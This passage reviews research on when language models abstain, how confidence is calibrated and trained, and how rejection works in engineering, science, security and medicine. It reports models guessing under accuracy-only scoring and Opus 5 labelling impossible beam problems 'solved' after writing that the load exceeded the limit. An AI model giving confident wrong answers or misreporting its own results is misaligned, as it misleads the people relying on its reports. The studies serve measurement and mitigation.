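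The result still allows a model to avoid errors by always saying "I don't know", but such a model imitates the training text very poorly, so δ is large. Models therefore have to learn to decline in later training, and Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual tests discourage this. If a right answer earns 1 point and everything else earns 0, a guess with any chance of being right scores better on average than declining. On 100 questions with a 5% chance each, guessing earns five points on average and declining earns none. Of ten popular benchmarks they examined, nine gave no credit for "I don't know" and one gave partial credit. They doubt that adding special tests for false answers will help while the main tests still reward guessing.

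*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, *Nature*, 2026) compares two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. o4-mini got 20.6% right and 76.8% wrong. GPT-5-mini got 16.0% right and 20.8% wrong, and declined the rest. On accuracy alone, o4-mini is better, even though it gave almost four times as many wrong answers.

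Under a prompt that forbade abstaining, GPT-5-mini answered 21.8% of questions correctly and o4-mini 20.2%. GPT-5-mini's lower accuracy in the ordinary test was therefore due to declining questions rather than to having less knowledge. When it could decline, it gave 5.8 fewer right answers and 55.9 fewer wrong ones per 100 questions, so it avoided nearly ten wrong answers for each right one lost.

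### Confidence targets and behavioral calibration

As a remedy, Kalai and colleagues propose stating a confidence target *t* in the question, along with a matching penalty for wrong answers. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0 and a wrong answer loses *t*/(1 − *t*), so answering raises the expected score only when confidence is above *t*. The 2025 paper lists penalties of 1, 2 and 9 for targets of 0.5, 0.75 and 0.9, but the formula gives 3 for a target of 0.75, which is the value the *Nature* paper uses. A penalty of 2 would make it worth answering at any confidence above 0.67.

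They want the test to state its target because the right penalty for a wrong answer depends on the use. A wrong guess about an acronym does less harm than one about an elevator's weight limit. If a test hides its penalty, a model that declines often will score best under some penalties, and a model that answers more often will score best under others. If the test states the penalty, the same model can adjust how often it declines and score best under all of them.

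Kalai and colleagues call this ability behavioral calibration. At every stated target, a behaviorally calibrated model answers if its probability of being right is above the target and declines otherwise. (Their definition reverses the comparison, but the scoring rule makes the meaning clear.) Such a model would give an answer it is 80% sure of at targets of 0.5 and 0.75, and decline at 0.9. At 0.9 it could instead give a vaguer answer that does reach the target, such as "in autumn" rather than a date. The model never has to state a probability, because an evaluator can check the behavior by comparing right and wrong answers across targets.

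The *Nature* paper tests whether stated penalties would encourage developers to adopt a simple safeguard. The model answers twice, checks whether its two answers agree, and declines if they don't. The table compares each model's scores with and without this check:

| Model | Accuracy, no penalty stated | Accuracy with the check | Score at a stated penalty of 1 | Score with the check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
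| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 | 0.61 | 0.46 | 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 | 0.42 | 0.18 | 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 | 0.36 | 0.22 | 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 | 0.34 | 0.14 | 0.17 |

The check lowers accuracy for all four models but raises all their scores when a point is deducted for each error. Kalai and colleagues report that it also helps when the stated penalty is zero. In that condition, the model used its second answer to pick the better of the two and never declined, so the improvement did not come from declining.

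The models declined more often as the stated target rose, but not often enough. At penalties of 3 and 9, all four scored below zero without the check, so they would have done better by declining every question. Kalai and colleagues concede that people seldom state a confidence threshold when they ask a question. A model could therefore follow stated targets well in a test and still guess too often in ordinary use.

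### Whether models follow a stated threshold

Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, ran a more detailed test on open models. The main set was 12 versions of four models with 3 to 8 billion parameters (OLMo 3, OLMo 2, Tulu 3 and SmolLM3), from three stages of their later training. Moon used the wording from the *Nature* paper, which tells the model to abstain if its probability of being right is below *t*. A right answer scores 1 point, an abstention *t* and a wrong answer 0, which is the penalty rule on a different scale. On 1,000 trivia questions with a threshold of 0.75, all 12 versions scored lower than they would have by always abstaining.

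On half of the questions, Moon also tried adding one line telling the model to reply only with its answer or with "I abstain". These are the shares of questions on which the models abstained:

| Model | No line, *t* = 0.5 | No line, *t* = 0.9 | With line, *t* = 0.5 | With line, *t* = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of the 12 versions | 24% | 19% | 93% | 92% |
| OLMo 3.1 32B | 66% | 66% | 79% | 80% |
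| Qwen3-14B | 19% | 19% | 63% | 66% |
| Phi-4 (14B) | 17% | 14% | 38% | 41% |

The extra line had a large effect on abstention, while the threshold had almost none. Without the line, the 12 versions even abstained slightly less at the stricter threshold. Other wording changes also had more effect than the threshold. At 0.75, two paraphrases of the rule led to abstention rates of 35% and 10%, and inviting the model to say "I don't know", with no threshold, led to a rate of 55%.

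A high abstention rate could still be correct if the model believed that nearly all its answers were below the threshold. Moon therefore looked for cases where a model declined a question at one threshold but answered it at a higher one, which no fixed set of beliefs could explain. Without the extra line, this happened on 13.5% of questions on average and on 40.1% for the worst version. With the line, the decisions were mostly consistent, so the models may have been following the rule but with little confidence in their answers. If so, they were too pessimistic, because a calibrated score applied to the same models could return 46% of the answers at a threshold of 0.5, and 71% of those were right.

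To test whether the models failed to follow the rule only because they lacked a usable estimate of their own accuracy, Moon showed them one of their own answers, told them its probability of being right, restated the rule and asked whether to give the answer or abstain. On a measure where 1 means following the rule exactly and 0 means ignoring the threshold, the 12 versions averaged 0.037. Qwen3-14B reached 0.46 and Phi-4 0.31, but both hardly changed their behavior when they had to judge their own answers. So having the probability is not enough, at least for open models of this size. Moon didn't test any of the leading commercial models.

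### Internal confidence and the decision to abstain

A model that ignores a stated threshold may still use its own confidence to decide when to abstain. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-4o 1,000 four-option questions made from SimpleQA and recorded the probability of its chosen option. They then asked the same questions with a fifth option, to abstain. The recorded probability, rescaled to match accuracy, predicted abstention far better than the question's difficulty or topic did. GPT-4o was about equally likely to answer or abstain at 77% confidence.

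They also intervened on Gemma 3 27B's activations. They averaged the activations over 25 questions where the model strongly preferred an answer, and separately over 25 where its preference was weak, then added or subtracted the difference between the two averages while it worked on new questions. The model abstained on 66.5% of questions when they pushed it toward low confidence and on 7.0% when they pushed it toward high confidence.

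This shows that something in the activations controls abstention, but it is weaker evidence that confidence does. Kumaran and colleagues sorted the questions by the gap between the probabilities of the best answer and the abstain option. The difference they added to the activations may therefore partly represent a preference for answering over abstaining, which would make the result less surprising. They estimate that about two-thirds of the effect came from shifting probability between the answers and the abstain option, but that measure has the same problem.

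A model can choose poorly when to decline even if its confidence drives the choice. GPT-4o got 63.7% of the questions right when it had to answer. When it could abstain, it got 30.0% right and 13.4% wrong. Abstaining therefore avoided 22.9 wrong answers per 100 questions but lost 33.7 right ones, or about 1.5 right answers lost for each wrong one avoided. Withholding answers at random would have lost about 1.8 right answers for each wrong one avoided.

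Applying an outside threshold to GPT-4o's probabilities should have worked much better than letting the model decide. Kumaran and colleagues report an AUROC of 0.90 for those probabilities. If that held on these questions, a filter returning the same share of answers (43.4%) would have had an error rate of at most 19%, compared with 31% for GPT-4o's own decisions. The prompt may partly explain the difference, since it included a warning that some questions might have no correct answer and that it was better to be safe, although every question had a correct answer.

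In a final test, the prompt stated a threshold between 0 and 100%. GPT-4o abstained more as it rose, unlike Moon's models, but its cutoff was far from the stated one. On average, the threshold at which it was equally likely to answer or abstain was roughly

$$T_{50} = 1.80 \times \text{confidence} - 97.6,$$

with both in percent. An answer with 80% confidence should pass any threshold below 80%, but GPT-4o already abstained half the time at a threshold of 46%. Gemma at first ignored nearly all the thresholds, so Kumaran and colleagues tried 20 paraphrases and kept the one that made it abstain most reliably at 100%. That is reasonable for studying how abstention works, but it overstates how well the model follows an ordinary instruction.

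The two studies are compatible. Both find that the stated number affects abstention much less than it should. GPT-4o's partial response to it may be due to the model's size, the multiple-choice format or the instruction to rate its confidence first.

### Rewarding accurate confidence

Training can target either the decision to abstain or the confidence behind it. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning*, first tried the decision. In reinforcement learning, the model produces answers, a program scores them, and training makes high-scoring behavior more likely. For each mathematics problem, they drew a threshold *t* at random and put it in the prompt, using the rule of Kalai and colleagues as the reward:

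$$R = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if the answer is right} \\ 0 & \text{if the model abstains} \\ -\dfrac{t}{1-t} & \text{if the answer is wrong} \end{cases}$$

In preliminary runs with Qwen3-4B, the model learned to abstain more, but how often it abstained depended little on *t*. It abstained often at *t* = 0, where a wrong guess carries no penalty. Wu and colleagues attribute this to the constantly changing threshold, which makes the reward noisy.

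They then had the model state a confidence *q* with each answer and left the threshold outside. To get a reward that suits every threshold, they imagined applying each one in turn, returning the answer if *q* is at least *t*. On a rescaled version of the rule, a right answer earns 1, a wrong one −1 and an abstention 2*t* − 1. Averaging over all thresholds from 0 to 1 gives

$$R = 2qv - q^2 = v - (q - v)^2,$$

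where *v* is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. This is the usual point for a right answer minus the Brier score.

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, had already used the same formula in RLCR (reinforcement learning with calibration rewards). They proved that it rewards both accuracy and honest confidence. If an answer has probability *p* of being right and the model states confidence *q*, the average reward is 2*pq* − *q*², which is highest when *q* = *p*. For an answer with a 60% chance of being right, stating 60% earns 0.36 on average, 90% earns 0.27 and 100% earns 0.20. A model that states *q* = *p* averages *p*², so it earns the most by choosing the answer most likely to be right.

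The same proof fails for some other measures of calibration, such as the logarithmic score, whose penalty has no upper limit. If that score replaced the Brier score in the reward, an honest answer with a 50% chance of being right would earn 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19 on average. A deliberately absurd answer with a stated confidence of zero would earn 0, so the model would learn to give absurd answers to hard questions.

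Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on questions from HotpotQA, which require combining facts from several paragraphs, and removed some of the needed paragraphs. They compared RLCR with ordinary training, which rewards only right answers:

| Training and score | AUROC, HotpotQA | Calibration error, HotpotQA | AUROC, six other sets | Calibration error, six other sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, stated confidence | 0.50 | 0.37 | 0.50 | 0.46 |
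| Ordinary, word probability | 0.72 | 0.36 | 0.60 | 0.42 |
| Ordinary, separate trained classifier | 0.66 | 0.07 | 0.58 | 0.24 |
| RLCR, stated confidence | 0.69 | 0.03 | 0.68 | 0.21 |

RLCR was almost as accurate as the ordinary model on HotpotQA (62.1%, compared with 63.0%), and its confidence was much better calibrated. But ranking matters more than calibration for a filter, and on HotpotQA the ordinary model's word probabilities ranked answers slightly better, with no extra computation. RLCR's clear advantage was on the unfamiliar question sets, but even there its calibration error of 0.21 is too large for an operator to set the threshold directly from the cost formula.

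Wu and colleagues report that their version, trained on mathematics, improved the ratio of right to wrong answers more than GPT-5's own confidence did. On a set of hard competition problems, the logarithm of this ratio rose by 0.806 for their 4-billion-parameter model and by 0.207 for GPT-5, averaged over all thresholds. If the logarithms are natural, these gains correspond to factors of about 2.2 and 1.2. Each gain is measured against the model's own ratio without abstention, so the small model benefited more from filtering but didn't necessarily make fewer errors than GPT-5.

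A reward can also target ranking directly. In *Aligning Language Models with Selective Prediction*, the model answers a batch of questions several times and states its confidence each time. The training program ranks all *N* answers by confidence and gives the answer at rank *r*, counted from the least confident, a weight of

$$\alpha_r = \sum_{j=1}^{r} \frac{1}{N-j+1}.$$

A right answer scores plus this weight and a wrong one scores minus it. For the ten answers in the earlier example, the right answer at 0.95 would score 2.93, the wrong one at 0.90 would score −1.43, and the wrong one at 0.40 would score only −0.10. The area under the risk-coverage curve can be written as a count with the same weights, but it counts only errors. Minimizing the area also favors ranking right answers above wrong ones, but it gives the model no signal from its right answers and no incentive to widen the gap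 in confidence between the two.

The paper reports a better trade-off between risk and coverage than RLCR, on both familiar and unfamiliar tasks. The reward depends only on the order of the scores, so it doesn't calibrate them, and an operator would still need a calibration set to choose the threshold.

### Training the decision or filtering from outside

These confidence rewards produce a better score, and an outside rule still makes the decision. Moon compared that arrangement with leaving the decision to the model. The outside filter used a self-check and converted the result into a calibrated probability using marked answers. The alternative was the stated threshold plus the line offering "I abstain". The table gives the results for the 12 small models, with points per 100 questions under the matching penalty:

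| Threshold | Coverage, model decides | Coverage, outside filter | Points, model decides | Points, outside filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 7% | 46% | 5 | 18 |
| 0.75 | 9% | 17% | 3 | 5 |
| 0.9 | 8% | 4% | −5 | 1 |

The filter scores clearly higher at a threshold of 0.5, mainly because it answers far more questions. At 0.75, the difference is within the margin of error. Both methods score well below a perfect filter, which would get about 47 points at every threshold because the models knew the answers to about 47% of the questions.

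The filter also had the advantage of being calibrated on marked answers from the same sets of questions it was tested on. When Moon calibrated it on TriviaQA and applied it to the more obscure questions in PopQA, it let through 29% of the answers at a threshold of 0.75 and scored below zero. Letting the model decide worked better in that case. When the filter was calibrated on PopQA and applied to TriviaQA, it withheld too many answers but still did clearly better than the model's own decisions at a threshold of 0.5.

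Moon then trained OLMo 3 to make the decision itself, using examples from the outside filter. At stated thresholds of 0.5 and 0.9, the model learned to answer the questions the filter would have answered and to say "I don't know" to the rest. At 0.5, it answered 31% of new questions. At 0.3, which the training had not included, it answered only 17%, although a lower threshold should produce more answers.

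Training on four thresholds instead of two corrected the order, so the model answered fewer questions at higher thresholds: 64% at 0.3, 27% at 0.5 and 5% at 0.75. It scored 4.8 points per 100 questions at the new threshold of 0.6 and about zero at 0.75, while the outside filter scored 7.9 and 3.6. The model's tendency to decline was also fragile, since adding "Keep your reply to a few words" to the prompt made it answer 93% of questions at 0.75.

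The outside filter needed relatively few marked answers. At 0.75, it lost 4.2 points per 100 questions with 100 marked answers, but earned 2.3 with 200 and 3.6 with all 2,540. Without calibration, the self-check lost 88.7 points because the model rated far too many of its wrong answers as true.

These results don't rule out training a model to decide when to decline. In a single run, Qwen2.5-7B with the same training earned 8.8 points per 100 questions at a threshold of 0.75, which it had not seen in training, while the untrained model lost 5.4. Moon also cites a 2025 study by Mohamadi, Wang and Li, *Honesty over Accuracy*, in which models trained for one fixed penalty beat an outside filter when the penalty was high. A model with one fixed penalty has an easier task than one that must adjust to any number in the prompt. An operator with one stable use might therefore gain from such training,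 while one who needs an adjustable threshold is better off with an outside filter and marked answers to the same kind of question.

### Measuring how often models guess

Models differ widely in how readily they decline. The testing firm Artificial Analysis measures this with AA-Omniscience, a test of factual knowledge, and reports what it calls the hallucination rate. This is the number of wrong answers as a share of all the questions the model didn't answer correctly:

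$$\text{hallucination rate} = \frac{\text{wrong}}{\text{wrong} + \text{declined}}$$

Selective risk has the same numerator but divides by the answers returned, right and wrong. The two can differ greatly, as the SimpleQA results for GPT-5-mini and o4-mini show alongside an invented model:

| Model | Right | Wrong | Declined | Hallucination rate | Selective risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% | 25% | 57% |
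| o4-mini | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% | 97% | 79% |
| Invented model | 80% | 16% | 4% | 80% | 17% |

The invented model answers most questions correctly and guesses at nearly all the rest, so its hallucination rate is much higher than GPT-5-mini's even though its answers are far more reliable. The rate also gives full credit for every question a model declines, including those it would have answered correctly, so a model that declined everything would score zero, the best possible result.

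A model can also have both a high hallucination rate and high accuracy. According to the blog Live in the Future, GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released in April 2026, answered 57% of the AA-Omniscience questions correctly, the highest score of any model at the time, but had a hallucination rate of nearly 90%. Out of every 100 questions, it got about 38 wrong and declined only about five, which gives a selective risk of about 40%.

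If a model had the same hallucination rate but got 90% of the questions right, its selective risk would be only about 9%. A user choosing a model therefore needs to know both its accuracy and its hallucination rate. An operator planning to add an outside filter also needs to know how well the model's confidence ranks the answers it gives.

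## How well rejection works in science, engineering and security

Most tests of confidence scores use trivia or exam questions, which nearly always have an answer, but a request in technical work may not have one. An engineer might ask for the stresses in a beam under a load that would make it collapse, and any number the model returns would be wrong. A useful system has to reject such requests without also rejecting the ones it could solve.

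### What a fair test needs

In technical tests, a solver can check calculations, but open questions usually need expert graders. Cappello, Madireddy and colleagues (2025), in *EAIRA*, describe an expert-graded test on atomic layer deposition, a technique for making materials. Six specialists wrote the questions, and seven graded GPT-4o's answers from 1 to 5. The overall quality score was 3.7, but 36% of the questions received at least one below-average score, and at least five cases of invented content were found on closer review. More specific questions tended to get less accurate answers.

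The test also needs valid problems, because a model that rejects everything catches every flawed problem, and only the valid ones show how many right answers it loses. The valid and flawed problems also have to look alike. Yang and Wang (2026), in *Calculation and Rejection Diverge in Language Models Tested at Known Mechanical Limits*, report that in their earlier set of engineering problems, the stated load or speed alone separated flawed problems from valid ones with an AUROC of 0.94 to 1.00, so a model could have passed without doing any mechanics. In their new set, the same check gives 0.48 to 0.57, which is close to chance.

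Results should also appear separately for each subfield or type of case, because a filter can improve the average by dropping one type. *Convolutional, State-Space and Transformer Liver-Tumor Segmentation Models Trained on Hepatocellular Carcinoma* (2026) gives an example from image models rather than language models. Passing the least confident 30% of scans to a person cut the share of complete failures from 28.8% to 7.2%. But 66% of the 35 scans passed on had tumors smaller than 5 mL, and on 22 of them the model had marked no tumor. A clinic that wanted help with small tumors would gain much less from this filter than the average suggests.

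### Beams and disks at known distances from failure

Yang and Wang's study, from October 2026, meets most of these requirements. It uses two kinds of problem. In one, a steel beam rests on three supports, and the model has to work out what happens when someone loads and unloads it. Above a certain load, the beam collapses. In the other, a turbine disk spins faster than its operating speed, and above a certain speed it bursts. Two solvers with different algorithms computed each limit. Yang and Wang then set the load or speed *d* at a chosen distance from the limit *c*:

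$$m = \frac{d}{c} - 1$$

At *m* = 0.30 the load is 30% above the collapse load, so no state of the beam satisfies the stated mechanics. At *m* = −0.30 the problem is valid.

The main set had 20 impossible and 20 valid beams, between 0.3% and 30% from the limit, and 18 impossible and 18 valid disks, between 0.3% and 6% from the limit. A finer set included distances as small as 0.01%. Yang and Wang made 4,860 calls to 12 models, including follow-up experiments. They did not tell the models in the prompt that some problems were impossible. Each reply had to give several quantities and one overall status, "solved" or "cannot solve". A problem counted as rejected if the model chose "cannot solve" or left out a required value.

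The model sets this status itself and does not give a numerical confidence score. Operators therefore have no threshold to adjust, and each model has one rejection rate and one false alarm rate. The status "cannot solve" also covers both problems that have no solution and problems that are too hard for the model.

| Model | Impossible beams rejected (of 20) | Impossible disks rejected (of 18) | Valid problems solved (of 38) | False alarms (of 38) |
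|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5.5 | 20 | 18 | 38 | 0 |
| GPT-6.1-Sol | 20 | 18 | 38 | 0 |
| GPT-6-Astra | 20 | 18 | 37 | 0 |
| GPT-6-Sol | 19 | 17 | 30 | 0 |
| Sonnet 5.5 | 18 | 17 | 33 | 0 |
| Fable 5.1 | 15 | 17 | 38 | 0 |
| Haiku 5.5 | 7 | 12 | 31 | 0 |
| GPT-6-Luna | 19 | 10 | 6 | 18 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 3 | 18 | 34 | 0 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 2 | 17 | 38 | 0 |
| Opus 5 | 1 | 9 | 38 | 0 |
| Opus 4.8 | 0 | 5 | 36 | 0 |

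Anthropic's Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6.1-Sol made no mistakes here. They also rejected all 32 impossible problems in the finer set, bringing their total to 70 out of 70. Neither model raised a false alarm on 70 valid problems, so its true false-alarm rate is at most about 4%, at 95% confidence (Clopper-Pearson bound).

GPT-6-Luna's results show why a test of rejection also needs valid problems. The model rejected 19 of the 20 impossible beams, about as many as the best models, but it also flagged 18 of the 38 valid problems and solved only six. Half of the problems in this test were impossible. If only one request in 20 were impossible and the rates stayed the same, the model would flag about 488 of every 1,000 requests, and about 450 of those would be false alarms.

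Opus 5 has the opposite fault. It rejected only one impossible beam and accepted some loads 30% above the collapse load. If rejecting an impossible problem and not flagging a valid one both count as correct decisions, Opus 5 made 48 correct decisions out of 76 and GPT-6-Luna made 49. Despite the similar totals, the practical difference is large, because Opus 5 also solved every valid problem.

Gemini 4 Argon's low score on beams has a different cause. It returned no answer for 15 of the 17 impossible beams it failed to reject, mostly because it ran out of time, and Yang and Wang counted these as misses. In practice, a missing answer does less harm than a wrong one marked "solved".

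### Why Opus 5 accepted beams that would collapse

Poor arithmetic doesn't explain these results. In separate questions, Yang and Wang asked the models only for the limit, and Opus 5 calculated it precisely enough in all ten cases. Even the least precise of the 12 models had a median error of only 0.014%, about 700 times smaller than a 10% overload.

Some of the replies contain the right conclusion. In one problem, the beam could carry only about 1.701 times the reference load, but the applied load was 2.211 times the reference load. Opus 5 wrote that the load exceeded the limit, but it still gave a value, which was for the beam at the point of collapse, and reported the status "solved". Software that reads only the status would have passed this value on.

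Opus 5, Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.8 Flash together accepted 74 impossible problems in the main set. In 27 of these replies, all from the two Opus models, the model wrote that the load or speed was too high or gave a limit below it. Another 29 contain answers that fit a different, solvable problem, such as one with a stronger beam. The remaining 18 show no sign that the model checked the limit. The exact split is uncertain because a text-matching rule sorted the replies, and a second model agreed with it on only 83 of a sample of 94.

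The wording of the beam problems was partly at fault. Two steel sections meet at the middle support, and the text did not say which one determines the strength there. Standard theory uses the weaker one, but 14 of the 20 impossible beams become possible if the stronger one is used. Yang and Wang therefore ran the problems again, specifying the weaker section and declaring the data exact. Opus 5 rejected five of the 20 clarified beams but none of the originals in the same run. It accepted the other 15, although it stated in 13 of those replies that the load was beyond the limit.

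Results for very small overloads should count for less. An engineer might reasonably attribute a load 0.03% above the limit to rounding, and Fable 5.1 seemed to do something similar. In a special set of closely spaced beams, it accepted all six that were 0.03% over the limit and rejected all six that were 0.1% over. In the main set, every impossible beam overloaded by 3% or less becomes possible for some values within the rounding of its data. Loads 10% or more above the limit stayed impossible in every combination of rounding that Yang and Wang tested, so rounding is unlikely to justify accepting them.

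### Asking only whether the design is possible

A model that accepts an impossible design when asked for a full answer may still recognize that it is impossible when asked only about that. To test this, Yang and Wang created 40 new beam designs and 40 new disk designs, half of each impossible. They asked for full answers, with "cannot solve" to be chosen if any requested quantity had no valid value. In a separate call, they asked only whether the beam could carry the stated load without collapsing, or whether the disk could reach its stated speed without bursting.

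In full answers, Opus 5 accepted 21 of the 40 impossible designs. When asked only about feasibility, it rejected all 40 and none of the 40 valid ones. The difference was largest close to the limit. Of the ten beams that exceeded the limit by 0.03% or 0.1%, Opus 5 rejected none in full answers and all ten when asked only about feasibility. Gemini 3.8 Flash, which was given only the beams, accepted six of the 20 impossible ones in full answers. When asked only about feasibility, it accepted none of them and rejected no valid beams.

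The short question helped GPT-6-Luna in a different way, by stopping it from flagging any valid disks, and the model still rejected 14 of the 20 impossible ones. In full answers, it flagged at least ten of the 20 valid disks with every version of the prompt, citing reasons that included the difficulty of the problem and limits it had miscalculated.

A system could therefore ask the feasibility question first and request a full answer only if the reply is yes. Yang and Wang suggest this but want more tests before anyone relies on it. The feasibility question also makes the task easier by naming the limit to check, and someone who hadn't thought of collapse wouldn't know to ask about it. Each problem in this study has a single limit, but a real design can fail in many ways.

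Yang and Wang tried several ways to improve the full answers. Most of them helped with some problems and not with others:

- **Clearer wording.** On the original beams, Opus 5 rejected three of 20 with the ordinary instruction and ten with the explicit one. With a separate status for each requested quantity, it rejected 14. On new problems, separate statuses led to four more rejections of beams but fewer of disks.
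- **A stated penalty.** The prompt stated a confidence target of 90%, with the matching penalty of nine points for a wrong answer. Opus 4.8's rejections of impossible disks rose from five to all 18 without false alarms, and Opus 5's rose from nine to 18. But with the same prompt, Haiku 5.5 flagged 16 of the 20 valid beams.
- **A calculator.** Access to a Python tool made no measurable difference for Opus 5 or Fable 5.1. In 22 of the 28 impossible problems that Opus 5 accepted with the tool, its own code had printed a limit below the stated load or speed.

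Yang and Wang found no evidence that Opus 5 accepts impossible beams to keep the valid answers in a question. Three of the four quantities in the original beam problems remain valid beyond collapse, so answering "cannot solve" discards three right answers. If Opus 5 were avoiding that loss, it should reject fewer beams when the question includes more valid quantities. Yang and Wang predicted a drop of at least 30 percentage points, but rejections rose from 14 of 20 with no valid quantities to 18 of 20 with three. The study does not establish the cause.

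### Scientific claims, chemical reactions and molecules

Studies in other fields do test numerical scores. The system in *Knowing When Not to Answer*, from February 2026, has a language model break a scientific claim or question into conditions that must hold. A separate, smaller model then compares each condition with each sentence of the evidence and estimates the probability that the sentence supports it and the probability that it contradicts it. For each condition *i*, the system keeps the highest value of each kind. The confidence score is the largest gap between the two among the essential conditions:

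$$\text{confidence} = \max_i \left| s_i^{\text{support}} - s_i^{\text{contradict}} \right|$$

The paper concludes that abstention greatly reduces errors at moderate coverage. Its own figures for PubMedQA, a set of biomedical questions with the answers yes, no and maybe, don't support this at 80% or 90% coverage:

| Model | Error without a filter | Error at 90% coverage | Error at 80% coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
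| Flan-T5-large | 44.0% | 45.1% | 46.3% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 51.5% | 54.2% | 56.0% |
| DeepSeek | 56.0% | 57.5% | 59.0% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 60.0% | 63.3% | 61.9% |
| Mistral Large | 62.5% | 65.1% | 66.3% |
| GPT-5.2 | 65.0% | 67.5% | 65.6% |

For all six models, the returned answers were wrong slightly more often with the filter than without it, so withholding answers at random would have worked better on average. This is possibly because the score depends on the single strongest condition, so one well-supported detail can give a high score to an answer whose other conditions lack evidence. The areas under the risk-coverage curves, between 0.39 and 0.46, suggest the score helps at lower coverage.

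On SciFact, a set of scientific claims, the error fell from about 60% without a filter to about 50% at 80% coverage. This result is doubtful because in a control experiment with the evidence check switched off, the system answered "not enough information" every time and got every claim right. That can happen only if every claim in the test had that label, either by selection or through a mistake in the answer key. The test therefore can't show how many correct verdicts of "supported" or "refuted" a threshold would withhold.

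Cappello and colleagues asked GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, both now far out of date, to predict the products of chemical reactions. They sampled several answers to each question and measured how much these varied. This variation separated right answers from wrong ones well, with an AUROC between 0.86 and 0.99, even though the models got few reactions right. When the models predicted properties of molecules instead, the AUROC was only 0.546 to 0.774.

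When a model gets few questions right, many of the answers that pass a confidence threshold can still be wrong. Suppose a threshold lets through 75% of right answers and 5% of wrong ones, which is roughly what an AUROC of 0.95 allows. If the model gets 600 of 1,000 questions right, the system returns 450 right answers and 20 wrong ones, an error rate of about 4%. If the model gets only 100 right, the system returns 75 right answers and 45 wrong ones, an error rate of 38%.

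Cappello and colleagues also used a check well suited to chemistry. Chemists can write the same molecule as several different text strings (aspirin has at least six), and a model that understands the molecule should give the same answer for each. Switching to an equivalent string lowered accuracy on most of the property questions and on reaction prediction, so some correct answers depended on which string the question used.

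*When should we trust the annotation?* examines another system with low accuracy. It uses neural networks, rather than a language model, to identify molecules from mass spectra, which record the masses of the fragments a molecule breaks into. The system predicts which of 4,096 structural features the molecule has, then ranks up to 256 candidate molecules by how well they match those features. Its first choice is right for only 13% of spectra, and the right molecule is among its top 20 for 48%.

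The researchers set thresholds with a corrected Clopper-Pearson search. For the top-20 list, the system could keep up to 87% of the spectra with an error limit of 50%. Without any filter, the list misses the right molecule 52% of the time, so this limit requires only a small improvement. For the first choice alone, the search could guarantee an error limit for only a small part of the data.

The study also shows that a score has to measure uncertainty about the answer the user receives. The researchers rated each score from 0, for a perfect ordering, to 1, for a random one. For the first choice, uncertainty about the ranking of the candidates got 0.35, while uncertainty about the structural features got 0.92, little better than random. The system can be sure of the features and still pick the wrong molecule if several candidates share them. Counting the candidates, which requires no neural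 network, got 0.55. For the top-20 list, counting got 0.39 and the best score got 0.32, so much of what the best score detects may be that some spectra have more candidates than others.

### Rules for detecting attacks on websites

In security, Amazon Web Services rejects faulty detection rules using a validation score, which is a confidence score from a separate checker. *RuleForge* (Garg, Hager and colleagues, 2026) describes how a language model writes these rules to recognize web requests that exploit a known software flaw. A rule that is too narrow misses attacks, and one that is too broad treats ordinary visitors as attackers.

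To check each rule, Claude 3.7 Sonnet estimates the probability that the rule misses some of the malicious requests and the probability that it reacts to something that merely tends to accompany the flaw. Subtracting each estimate from 1 gives two scores, and the rule passes if the first is at least 0.5 and the second at least 0.7. For example, estimates of 0.4 and 0.2 give scores of 0.6 and 0.8, so the rule passes.

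Garg and colleagues multiplied the scores together and evaluated the result on 100 rules, which they tested on real web traffic. They counted a rule as good if more than 70% of the internet addresses it matched were already listed as malicious. The AUROC was 0.75 and the calibration error was 0.17. With only 100 rules, the true AUROC could easily be 0.1 higher or lower.

They also generated rules for 50 software flaws with and without the scores. With the scores, the system produced the same number of good rules, but 67% fewer that flagged harmless traffic and 71% fewer that matched nothing. This comparison measures the combined effect of filtering by the threshold and correcting failed rules, because when a rule failed, the model received the checker's reasons and could try again up to five times. Retrying probably also explains why filtering didn't reduce the total number of good rules.

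The wording of the questions made a large difference. When Garg and colleagues asked the model how confident it was in its own rule, it always answered between 0.7 and 0.9, which did not help separate good rules from bad ones. Questions about specific faults worked better than general ones, and asking whether a rule had problems worked better than asking whether it was correct. The checker still missed some faults. When Garg and colleagues compared its reasons with those of human experts for nine rules, they matched for six, and the checker was too confident about the other three.

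### Clinical decisions

One recent clinical study gives both coverage and error. In *On-premise medical AI agents for reliable clinical decision-making* (2026), the system handles a case itself only if its confidence is high enough, and otherwise passes it to a clinician. The researchers compared two scores, one for how consistently the agent arrived at its diagnosis and one from the model's internal probability:

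| Score | Threshold | Cases kept | Accuracy on kept cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consistency | 0.90 | 49.4% | 98.9% |
| Internal probability | 0.98 | 22.5% | 97.6% |

For every 1,000 cases, each of these filters lets through about five wrong diagnoses, but the consistency score lets through about 489 right ones, compared with 220 for internal probability. Clinicians would have to review the other 506 cases with the consistency score and 775 with internal probability.

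Stated confidence has done much worse in medicine, at least with older models. In *When Agentic LLMs Trust Poisoned Tools* (2026), 21 models had to tell real clinical guidelines from altered ones and were right 59.4% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Their average stated confidence was 0.747 when they were right and 0.654 when they were wrong. A threshold of 0.90 would have let through 35.5% of all errors, and 85.1% of those made by the small model GPT-4.1-Nano. Only GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek Reasoner were clearly more confident when they were right.

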